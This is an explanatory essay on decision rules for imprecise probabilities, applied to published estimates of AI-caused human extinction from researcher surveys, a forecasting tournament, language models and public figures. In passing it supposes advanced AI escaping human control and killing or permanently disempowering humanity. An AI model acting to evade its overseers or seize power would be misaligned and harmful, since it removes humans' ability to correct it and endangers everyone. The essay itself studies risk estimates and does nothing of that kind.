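# What to do when published estimates of AI extinction run from near zero to near certainty

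## A range instead of a probability, and three rules for choosing

Some researchers think that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, either because people lose control of systems more capable than themselves or because people use such systems to kill on an enormous scale. This has never happened, so nobody can calculate its probability from past frequencies. AI Impacts, a research project, has asked AI researchers for estimates in a series of surveys, and the Forecasting Research Institute has asked forecasters in a tournament. Scientists, executives and critics have also offered figures. The estimates range from exactly zero to near certainty.

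That makes the figures hard to use for making decisions. The standard method for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. This means multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adding up the products, and choosing the act with the largest total. The calculation requires a single probability of extinction, but there are hundreds of published estimates, and they conflict.

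Averaging the estimates would give a single number again, but the average of one estimate near 0 and another near 1 is about a half, which neither forecaster believes and which looks the same as the settled opinion of someone who thinks extinction is as likely as not. Averaging can also lose points on which everybody agrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example in which two people agree that two events are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Averaging gives each event a probability of 1/2, so if the events were independent, the probability of both happening would be 1/4. But the average of the two people's probabilities for both happening is 5/18, so the averaged probabilities no longer treat the events as independent.

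### Sets of priors

The alternative is to keep the disagreement and reason with all of it. A decision maker can replace a single probability with a *set of priors*, the collection of probability assignments they treat as admissible. (A prior is a probability held before further evidence comes in.) Philosophers also call this a credal set. It is like a committee inside one person's head, where each member has a precise opinion.

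For a yes-or-no event such as extinction, a single number p fixes each assignment, with probability p for extinction and 1 − p for survival. Published estimates are separate points, so treating them as an interval from the lowest to the highest means choosing to include the values in between. Most of the theory includes them, by requiring that a set containing two assignments also contain every weighted average of the two. This seems reasonable here, since a person who can rule out neither 1% nor 10% will struggle to say why 5% should be ruled out.

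There is less agreement about what an interval means than about how to calculate with one. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) distinguishes two states of mind that the same interval can describe. Someone may be committed to one exact probability but unable to say what it is, so the interval reflects poor self-knowledge. Or someone may knowingly decline to single out one probability. Levi calls only the second state indeterminate, and he thinks it needs a new theory of choice. In *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, Walley (1996) warns against treating an interval as bounds on a true but unknown probability, because he argues that in most problems such a probability has no useful meaning.

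Disagreement among confident forecasters does not by itself make anyone else's opinion indeterminate. Levi has argued that one person can be in conflict in the same way as a group, and Walley lists conflict between experts among the things that imprecise probabilities can model. But to adopt the forecasters' estimates as their own set of probabilities, decision makers have to regard each estimate as admissible, and whether they should do so for every published figure is in dispute.

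### Vacuous and near-vacuous sets

A set of priors is *vacuous* if it includes every probability from 0 to 1, and so gives no information about the event. It is *near-vacuous* if it excludes only values very close to 0 or 1. Evidence can change a near-vacuous set but not a vacuous one.

For two hypotheses, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. If we apply this rule to every prior in a vacuous set, 0 stays at 0, 1 stays at 1, and the priors in between shift but still cover every value between 0 and 1. The updated set is therefore the whole interval again, and no amount of ordinary evidence will narrow it. Walley accepted this in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He thought we should expect trivial results from a vacuous set because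 it is a trivial model, whereas sets that are merely "close to vacuous" can lead to reasonable conclusions.

The worked examples from here on use one near-vacuous set, the *working interval*, which runs from 0.01% to 99%. These endpoints are stipulated, not taken from a survey, and at least one published figure, zero, lies outside them. They are wide enough to represent the spread of opinion and narrow enough that evidence can still move them. Evidence a thousand times more likely if AI is safe than if it is fatal would lower the top of the interval from 99% to about 9%, and the bottom from 0.01% to about 0.00001%. Evidence with a ratio of ten to one, which would impress most people, would lower the top only to about 91%.

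### The three rules

Each act has one expected utility under a single prior but many under a set of priors, and the ranking of the acts may change from one prior to another. EU(a, p) is the expected utility of act a when the probability of extinction is p, and P is the set of priors.

Under *maxmin*, the decision maker judges each act by the prior that is worst for it, and takes the act whose worst figure is highest:

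choose the act a with the greatest value of min { EU(a, p) : p ∈ P }

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule its foundation in 1989, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. They proved that if a person's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, the person ranks acts exactly as though applying maxmin to some set of priors. Two of the axioms are distinctive. For an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, mixing two acts with the same third act never changes which of them is better, but Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act has a sure payoff. They also require that someone who is indifferent between two acts should like a mixture of them at least as much as either, which formalises aversion to uncertainty. Because the theorem derives the set of priors from the person's preferences, using published estimates as the set needs a separate justification.

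*E-admissibility* permits an act if at least one prior in the set makes it best among all the options:

permit a if some p ∈ P gives EU(a, p) ≥ EU(b, p) for every option b

The rule comes from Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, who set out the underlying view in *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974) and developed it in his book *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). Levi thought that a decision maker who has not ruled out a prior has also not ruled out the act that is best under it. He forbids any act that is not best under at least one admissible prior.

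*Maximality*, which Walley defended in his 1991 book, permits an act unless some single alternative has higher expected utility under every prior in the set:

permit a unless some option b gives EU(b, p) > EU(a, p) for every p ∈ P

Levi traces the word "maximal" to the economist Amartya Sen, who used it in the theory of social choice. The two permissive rules differ in the order of their quantifiers. An act is E-admissible if there is a single prior under which it is at least as good as every alternative. It is maximal if, for each alternative, there is some prior under which it is at least as good as that alternative, and this prior can differ from one alternative to the next.

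*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example in which the three rules produce different results. A coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 28% and 70%, and nothing more is known. Of the six bets on offer, two fail under all three rules. The other four are listed below.

| Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Lowest expected payoff | Probabilities of heads at which the bet is best |
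|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.12 | above 2/3 |
| 0 | 4 | 1.20 | below 2/5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.28 | between 2/5 and 2/3 |
| 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | none |

Maxmin selects the sure 2.35 because it has the highest worst-case expected value. E-admissibility forbids it and permits the other three bets, because at every probability of heads at least one of them is worth 2.40 or more. Maximality permits all four. It allows the sure 2.35 because no single bet is worth more across the whole range. The bet that pays 3 or 2 is worth only 2.28 if the probability of heads is 28%, and the two bets that can pay nothing are each worth even less somewhere in the range.

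The same bets show that filling in the gaps between estimates matters under some rules but not others. A bet's expected payoff changes in a straight line with the probability of heads, so its lowest value always falls at one end of the interval, and a bet that beats another at both ends beats it everywhere between. Maxmin and maximality therefore depend only on the two extreme priors, while E-admissibility can also depend on the priors between them. If 28% and 70% were the only priors in the set, the bet that pays 3 or 2 would be best under neither, and E-admissibility would no longer permit it. For published estimates of extinction, this means that the lowest and highest figures determine what maxmin and maximality permit, however many moderate figures lie between them.

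If the set contains a single prior, all three rules reduce to maximising expected utility. With only two options, E-admissibility and maximality agree, because an option that is best under no prior loses to the other under every prior. Any act that is E-admissible, or that maxmin selects, is also maximal. Troffaes points out that as the set of priors grows to reflect greater ignorance, E-admissibility and maximality permit the same acts or more, while maxmin usually still selects just one, even when the set is vacuous. E-admissibility and maximality may therefore leave several permitted acts and no ranking of them. Walley holds that any maximal act is then a reasonable choice. Levi allows a second criterion to decide among the permitted acts, and maxmin can be that criterion if it is applied only to E-admissible acts.

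### The break-even probability

How much the width of the interval matters depends on the decision. Take the simplest one: whether to adopt a safety measure. Let extinction cost 1. The measure costs c in the same units, and it cuts the probability of extinction by a fraction r. Without the measure the expected loss is p. With it, the expected loss is c + (1 − r)p. The measure is the better act when

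c + (1 − r)p < p, that is, when p > c/r.

The ratio c/r is the *break-even probability*, the probability of extinction at which the two acts have equal expected utility. Suppose the measure is as bad as a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction (c = 0.001) and removes a tenth of the risk (r = 0.1). The break-even probability is then 1%.

Estimates already fell on both sides of that line in 2022. From June to October, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together experts on the relevant dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy on short-term questions. The median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. The measure, which has a cost of 0.001, is worth having at 3%,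 where it saves 0.003 in expected loss, but not at 0.38%, where it saves 0.00038.

If the set of priors runs from 0.38% to 3%, E-admissibility and maximality permit either adopting the measure or doing without it. Maxmin requires the measure, because both acts do worst at the top of the interval, where the expected loss is 0.028 with the measure and 0.030 without it. These verdicts are the same for the working interval, whose top is thirty-three times higher. In a choice between two acts, once the set includes probabilities on both sides of the break-even point, widening it further doesn't change the verdicts.

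It does matter when the narrower interval lies wholly on one side. Here r stays at 0.1 and only the cost changes.

| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Priors from 0.38% to 3% | Working interval, 0.01% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | All three rules require the measure | Maxmin requires it; the other two permit either act |
| 0.001 | 1% | Maxmin requires it; the other two permit either act | The same |
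| 0.01 | 10% | All three rules reject the measure | Maxmin requires it; the other two permit either act |

The wide range therefore matters, for better or worse, for very cheap precautions and expensive ones. Very cheap precautions that both medians support become optional under the permissive rules once the set includes a prior of 0.01%. Expensive precautions that both medians weigh against become compulsory under maxmin once the set includes 99%. For precautions of middling cost, it makes no practical difference whether the set includes the most extreme figures.

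### The three-policy example

When there are only two options, E-admissibility and maximality always permit the same ones, and real policymakers have more than two. The rest of the comparison therefore uses a choice between proceeding with AI at the present pace, slowing down, and halting. Let p be the probability that AI built at the present pace is fatal.

| Policy | Payoff if AI built at the present pace is benign | Payoff if it is fatal |
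|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 |
| Slow | 70 | 40 |
| Halt | 60 | 60 |

The payoffs are also assumptions, on a scale where 0 is extinction and 100 is a future with the full benefits of AI. Halting is worth 60 in both columns because systems that nobody builds can't hurt anyone. Slowing gives up some of the benefit if there is no danger. If there is danger, slowing allows more time, which may or may not be enough, and one can read the 40 as an average over those two outcomes.

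Troffaes assumes, as is usual with these rules, that the probability of each state of the world does not depend on which act the decision maker chooses. The columns therefore describe whether AI would be fatal if built at the present pace. Halting development does not change that probability, so p can stay the same in every row, and the effect of the policy appears in the payoffs. Extinction itself would not work as a column heading, because its probability depends on whether humanity halts.

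The expected utility of proceeding is 100(1 − p), that of slowing is 70 − 30p, and that of halting is 60 regardless of p. No policy beats another in both columns, so the decision maker can't rule out any of the three before deciding which values of p to allow and which rule to apply to them.

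## The range in surveys of AI researchers and in the forecasting tournament

Two projects supply most of the published estimates. AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times since 2016, and thousands of AI researchers have answered it. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament (XPT) had far fewer participants, but they worked on their forecasts over several months.

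Both projects are better known for their medians than for their ranges. The medians for AI researchers and the tournament's forecasters lie between 0.38% and 10%. In the three-policy example, proceeding is the best policy at every probability below 40%, so a decision maker who considered only the medians would proceed under all three rules. Considering every individual answer would not settle the choice so easily, because the answers run from 0% to 100%.

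### The surveys of AI researchers

ESPAI goes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2022 they wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 738 people (17%) replied. In 2023 they added four venues, emailed 20,066 addresses and received responses from 2,778, or 15% of the addresses that worked. They offered $50 or an equivalent donation, because a pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate, and kept the invitations vague about the subject.

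Every participant answered a question about the long-run value of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants were told to assume that such machines would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each participant also received one of three questions about the probability of a more precisely worded outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The three questions differ in the cause and time frame they specify.

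| Question in 2023 | Cause or condition, as worded | Time limit | Answers | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run value | "HLMI will at some point exist" | None | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| General | "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Hundred-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

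The last three questions cover disempowerment as well as extinction, so a researcher who gives 1% to extinction and 20% to a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs should answer 21%. The answers to these questions are therefore upper limits on the probability of extinction alone.

They also differ from the p of the three-policy example, which is the probability that AI would be fatal if built at the present pace. No question in the table fixes the pace, so someone might answer 5% because they expect governments to step in before things go wrong, even though their p is higher.

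The question about long-run value is the oldest. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes in the 2016 round, and the median was 5% again in 2022 and 2023. The mean, however, fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of researchers who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median for "extremely good" outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022.

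AI Impacts collected the fourth round's answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%). After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies. On the general question, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, compared with 5% and 16.2% the year before.

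The median doubled when the share of respondents giving at least 10% rose by only four or five percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few more respondents give the higher number. If we pool the three extinction questions, about 47% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023, and Portfolio puts the figure for 2024 at 51%.

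The median and mean don't show how far apart the researchers are. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the spread for the 1,321 people who answered the general question in 2023. Their answers run from 0% to 100%, and the middle 90% run from 0% to 70%. So roughly one in twenty, or about 66 people, answered zero or something that rounds to it, and about as many answered 70% or more. The mean is more than three times the median because the high answers pull it up.

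Even without the highest and lowest 5% of estimates, the range extends well beyond 40%, the probability at which halting becomes better than proceeding in the three-policy example. So the range is not wide merely because of one or two extreme answers.

### The forecasting tournament

The XPT's organisers tried to help participants resolve their disagreements. They supplied background material, including earlier estimates where these existed, and asked for written reasons as well as numbers. They put experts and superforecasters into teams to argue with each other, paid for persuasive arguments, and rewarded participants for predicting what others would say. The organisers nevertheless found very little convergence within teams. Even the most active participants seldom changed their minds, so the disagreement isn't explained by people not having heard the other side's arguments.

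The tournament asked about a narrower outcome than ESPAI did. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and it counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were alive. A future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of machines would count towards an ESPAI answer but not an XPT answer. An ESPAI median could therefore be higher even if the two groups had the same expectations about AI.

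Grace and colleagues list the medians with 95% intervals. The groups were 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 people who work on existential risk in general.

| Group | Median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
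| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The last column gives a bootstrap interval for each group's median. Statisticians calculate it by drawing many new samples of the same size from the answers they have, with repetition allowed, and noting how much the median varies from sample to sample. The interval for AI experts means that another small group of similar people might well have had a median of 0.5%, or of 10%. The intervals do not show the range of individual answers within each group.

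In the forecasting tournament, some superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. They may have thought it impossible, or they may have rounded a tiny number down. Among the other superforecasters, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest, a spread of eleven orders of magnitude. The 29 AI experts gave much higher answers, which spanned fewer orders of magnitude. Apart from two very low ones, these ran fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. The general existential-risk experts, of whom there were only 15, gave answers within one or two orders of magnitude of each other.

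Most of the eleven orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest answers have little bearing on what to do. No probability exceeds 100%, so if the highest answer was 100 billion times the lowest, the lowest was at most 1 in 100 billion. At least seven of the eleven orders of magnitude therefore lie below 0.01%, the bottom of the working interval. In the three-policy example, the expected utility of proceeding is 99.99 at a probability of 0.01% and 100 at a probability of zero, so everyone in that part of the range will rank the three policies the same way. A rise from 10% to 90% is less than one order of magnitude, but it lowers the expected utility of proceeding from 90 to 10.

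The date in the question has a similar effect. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% and the AI experts' was 0.02%, which is 200 times as high. For 2050 the medians were 0.03% and 1.1%, a ratio of about 37, and for 2100 the ratio falls to about 8. But the gap in percentage points grows, from about 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. Expected utility depends on differences in probability, so for policies like those in the example, the disagreement in the longer-term forecasts matters more, even though the shorter-term ones look further apart on a logarithmic chart.

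### Why more answers make a wider range

A range shows only the smallest and largest answers. Each new answer either falls inside the range or widens it, so asking more people can never narrow it.

Suppose each respondent independently has a probability q of giving an answer of 99% or more. The chance that none of n respondents does so is (1 − q)^n. The table gives this chance for the group sizes in the two projects, with q set to 1%.

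| Number of answers | Where a group of that size occurs | Chance that nobody answers 99% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | General existential-risk experts, XPT | 86% |
| 29 | AI experts, XPT | 75% |
| 88 | Superforecasters, XPT | 41% |
| 149 | General question, ESPAI 2022 | 22% |
| 1,321 | General question, ESPAI 2023 | about 2 in a million |

Under this assumption all five groups hold the same spread of opinion, yet the smallest will probably include no extreme pessimists and the largest will almost certainly include some. The narrow range of answers from the 15 general existential-risk experts may reflect the group's small size as much as any agreement between them. Real groups do differ in opinion. Answers from the 29 AI experts reached near certainty even though the group was small, which suggests that such views are more common among them than one in a hundred, though a single expert with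 such a view could have been included by chance.

A larger sample gives more precise estimates of medians and percentiles, and it doesn't generally push them outwards as it does the range. Grace and colleagues report that the confidence band around their survey's average forecast of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive was thinner in 2023 than in 2022. They attribute this to the larger sample, since the individual predictions had not converged. A larger survey can therefore make the average look more certain even as a wider range makes the disagreement look worse.

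This is awkward for anyone who uses the range directly as a set of priors, because maxmin and maximality depend only on the extreme priors. In the three-policy example, maxmin recommends proceeding if the highest admitted probability is below 40% and halting if it is above. A survey team could therefore change the recommendation from proceeding to halting by sending more invitations, even if nobody had changed their mind or learned anything about AI.

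Respondents' mistakes make this worse. In the 2023 questions about timing, Grace and colleagues had to discard answers from 206 of 2,752 respondents because their probabilities fell for later dates, which is impossible for the chance that an event has happened by a given date. A question that asks for a single probability doesn't allow this check, so the team could discard only answers below 0 or above 100, and it found two. If each respondent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of entering 100% by mistake, there would be a 73% chance of at least one such error among 1,321 answers, and one would be enough to put the top of the range at 100%.

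A large number of answers produces a wide range only if the answers are reasonably independent. Kauk's study mainly examines answers that lack this independence, from 241 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Kauk put ESPAI's general question to each model word for word, five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models' estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers was five times as large.

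Kauk does not treat the models' agreement as knowledge, because they probably learned from much of the same text, including published surveys. Of their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, polls, experts, researchers or forecasters. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the low end of the price range to about 13% at the high end. Models released after early March 2026 agreed more closely with one another than earlier models did, but their estimates were no higher. A narrow range can come from copying, so it would be a mistake to treat the models' interval as a well-informed correction to the researchers' wider one.

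### Different questions and different people

Some of the spread within a survey comes from real differences of opinion, but some of the spread between surveys comes from the wording. In 2023, ESPAI asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause extinction or disempowerment, and asked others how likely this was to happen through loss of control of advanced AI. The general question includes loss of control, so it should draw higher estimates, but its median was 5%, against 10% for loss of control. No individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered each question. Chance could also explain the gap, since 47% gave at least 10% on the general question and 51% did on loss of control. Still, a decision maker who uses the medians has to choose between two figures that are in the wrong order.

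Chance is a less likely explanation for the differences in the survey's answers about timing. Grace and colleagues asked some participants for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year. In 2023 the median wait for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 17 years under the first wording and 34 under the second. The aggregate date was 2047 when the question was about automating all tasks, and 2116 when it was about automating all occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close. But adding an example about biased AI systems to a question on safety research did not change the answers.

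The largest framing effect comes from an experiment on members of the public that accompanied the XPT. The median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage, but 1 in 30 million when they were asked for odds and shown examples of very unlikely events. The second figure is lower by a factor of 1.5 million. Grace and colleagues describe the question as being about risk from AI, while others describe it as being about extinction from any cause by 2100. In either case, the experiment shows that estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked, but the lower figure belongs in the range of estimates of AI risk only if the question was about AI.

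A plausible explanation for the drop is that people who think in percentages usually choose whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. That is too high for somebody who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely. Odds make smaller probabilities easier to express, and the examples show how small a probability can be. But the examples may also have made people's estimates too low by suggesting that extinction is as unlikely as a freak accident. The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so readers can't tell from the two medians how much each change contributed. There is also no record of past extinctions to check either median against.

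Grace and colleagues accept that the same effect might influence AI researchers, but they expect it to be weaker because researchers have quantitative training and know the subject. They also observe that participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. One would expect the opposite if high estimates came from unfamiliarity with small numbers. This is some evidence against that explanation, though people who already believe extremely bad outcomes are likely have more reason to think about the risk.

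Survey results can depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. In 2019 another team surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences that ESPAI used in 2022, and 524 of the 2,652 it contacted took part. According to Grace and colleagues, that survey's median for an "extremely bad" outcome of high-level machine intelligence was 2%, compared with a steady 5% in ESPAI. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put it at 10% or higher, which is close to ESPAI's figures for a more severe outcome. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would not count as extinction, so we would expect the Cybernews figures to be clearly higher if the two samples held similar views.

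The difference was much larger for an audience at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted ESPAI's general question for people attending a talk on the subject. Before the talk, their median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. The study gives several reasons for the gap between these answers and the researchers' 5%: the audience was self-selected, chose from bands instead of entering a number, and answered more than two years later. The question also had an added parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", which may bring it nearer to the p of the three-policy example, since the question appears to be about what AI would do if nobody held it back. This change in wording also makes it impossible to say how much of the gap reflects who was in the audience.

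### Does ESPAI exaggerate the risk?

When the 2023 results appeared in January 2024, many headlines reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but Scientific American titled its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In October 2025 Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, published AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She argued that people underrated the survey's robustness because of misunderstandings, and accepted that the short write-up of the 2022 round might have contributed.

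Self-selection is the most obvious worry. In 2023 only 15% of the people contacted took part, and those who fear AI might be more willing to fill in a survey about its future. On the general question, 47% of respondents, or 7% of everyone contacted, gave at least 10%. From these figures alone, the true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7%, if all the non-respondents would have answered lower, to 92%, if all of them would have answered 10% or higher.

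AI Impacts has evidence that the bias is much smaller than these limits allow. Payment gave people a reason to take part whether or not they cared about the subject, and the invitations revealed little about it. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 left without answering anything, some perhaps because of the subject, but 95% of the rest finished it. Most of the groups the team compared responded at similar rates. The team also cites earlier work on online surveys, which suggests a response rate of around 10% for mailings of this size.

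Only 10.3% of participants said that they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, which limits how much a small group with a strong interest in the topic could have skewed the result. Suppose the same proportion holds among those who answered the general question, and that all of them answered 10% or more. Removing them would lower the share of answers at or above 10% from 47% to about 41%. That group therefore cannot explain the result, though a milder bias among everyone else remains possible.

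In *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, Jimmys Post's repost of a news report from January 2024, Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University objected that many AI experts have a poor record of predicting developments in AI. Grace and her colleagues answered that the 2016 survey had done fairly well at forecasting AI milestones. They do not claim that this makes the respondents good forecasters in general, and their paper lists the framing effects and the wide disagreement as signs that they are not. Success in predicting when a machine will beat people at a game is weak evidence that someone can forecast extinction, which depends on politics, warfare and human resilience as well as on machine learning. Grace put less weight on the exact percentage than on the finding that most AI researchers do not consider it strongly implausible that AI will destroy humanity.

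Respondents also may not treat the probabilities they enter as beliefs to act on. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when free to name anything. The site rightly notes that this doesn't refute ESPAI, since the samples and methods differ and a person can think a disaster possible while worrying more about immediate problems. But answering 10% on a survey commits the respondent to nothing, and we might expect someone who seriously believed there was a one-in-ten chance of extinction to mention it.

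If these criticisms are sound, the medians should be lower, but the range is much less affected. Even if the respondents were unrepresentative, some published AI researchers answered 0% and others answered 100%. Answers from the people who ignored the invitation could not have changed that range, because additional answers can't narrow a range and this one was already as wide as possible.

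## The range once prominent individuals are added

Scientists, executives and critics give estimates in interviews, essays and posts, usually under the name *p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom". These estimates can't widen the range, because the ESPAI answers already run from 0% to 100%. But unlike an anonymous respondent, a named person leaves a record of which event the estimate covers, by what date, and on what condition. These details differ so much from person to person that many of the estimates can't be compared directly.

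### Estimates above one half

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional forecast. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on making AI systems act as people intend, and Soares is its president. "It" is superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Yudkowsky had already written in TIME in March 2023 that everyone on Earth would most likely die if somebody built such a system under anything like present circumstances. He gave no percentage there. People who compile lists of p(doom) figures usually put him above 95%, which is most safely read as the probability of extinction if superintelligence is built by something like today's methods.

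Soares has given a figure with no such condition. When an interviewer asked him in October 2026 whether humans might not be around in ten years, he answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point", according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. He also said that he had paid nothing into his retirement account for ten years. That is somewhat better evidence than a survey answer that he believes his forecast, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is right. According to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, he doesn't think extinction is inevitable, and he wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems.

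Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives an even higher estimate. Journalists usually report it as 99.9% within a hundred years, after his June 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, and sometimes as 99.999999%. He argues that controlling a superintelligent system would require safeguards that never fail, however long the system runs. On this argument, the risk grows with time, so a very high estimate for a century doesn't imply a similar one for the next decade.

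### Estimates from 10% to a third

On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports. The event and the time horizon are clear, but the number is only a lower limit, so 11% and 60% would both fit it. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that he was not speaking for Anthropic and that he considers the risk from today's models low. His estimate therefore depends on how likely much more capable systems are to arrive within ten years, and it includes that uncertainty rather than assuming they will arrive.

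Hubinger's estimate changed as other people repeated it. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the day before and warned that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Coxon's warning contained no probability, but L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* credits him with a 10% estimate. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger correctly but restates his horizon as 2030, six years too early. Someone collecting estimates from the press could easily count this one post as two or three forecasts.

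Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, discussed the estimate on BBC television the same day. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and thought it very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%, but added that nobody knows how to give a sensible figure. The interviewer, not Hinton, had proposed both the 10% and the ten years, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*.

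Even so, his view had moved. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that the chance was 10% to 20% within thirty years, or roughly 3.5% to 7% per decade if spread evenly. By 2026 he was accepting 10% for a period a third as long, which is a higher risk per decade, although the percentages alone make him look slightly more optimistic. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, quotes him as saying that he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or fewer.

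Hinton had also said in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50%, and that he usually quoted 10% to 20% to take account of people who thought the risk smaller. The lower figure already averages in other people's opinions, which is sensible for someone who wants a single number, but the figure above 50% is better for a set of priors meant to preserve disagreement. Elon Musk said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton on a 10% or 20% chance that AI would end humanity, so the two entries are partly one opinion. By February 2025 Musk was speaking of a 20% chance of "annihilation", with no date.

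Two other well-known estimates in this band concern a vaguer event. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, told the Australian broadcaster ABC in July 2023 that he saw about a 20% chance of AI turning out "catastrophic". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Either phrase could cover outcomes short of extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship or a disaster that kills a billion people.

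Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told a conference on 23 October 2026 that there was a one-in-three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years, according to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026), a tabloid report that deserves some caution. That autumn, Paul Christiano, a longstanding safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term but gave no number (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). "Meaningful" could mean 2% or 30%, and loss of control need not end in extinction.

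### The low end

People who think the danger negligible seldom state a probability, so other people have supplied most of the low figures for them.

LeCun has said that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid. Some people who compile estimates have recorded this as "below 0.01%". If the chance of extinction by asteroid is about one in a million per century, as is often assumed, the same remark becomes "below 0.0001%". The hundredfold difference comes entirely from how people convert his remark into a number.

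Lists of extinction estimates often give the investor Marc Andreessen 0%. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error", because software has no wants. He also accepted that bad people would do bad things with AI, but gave no probability for how much harm they might do. A 0% estimate for extinction by any route is therefore an inference from his argument against one route, AI deciding to kill humanity.

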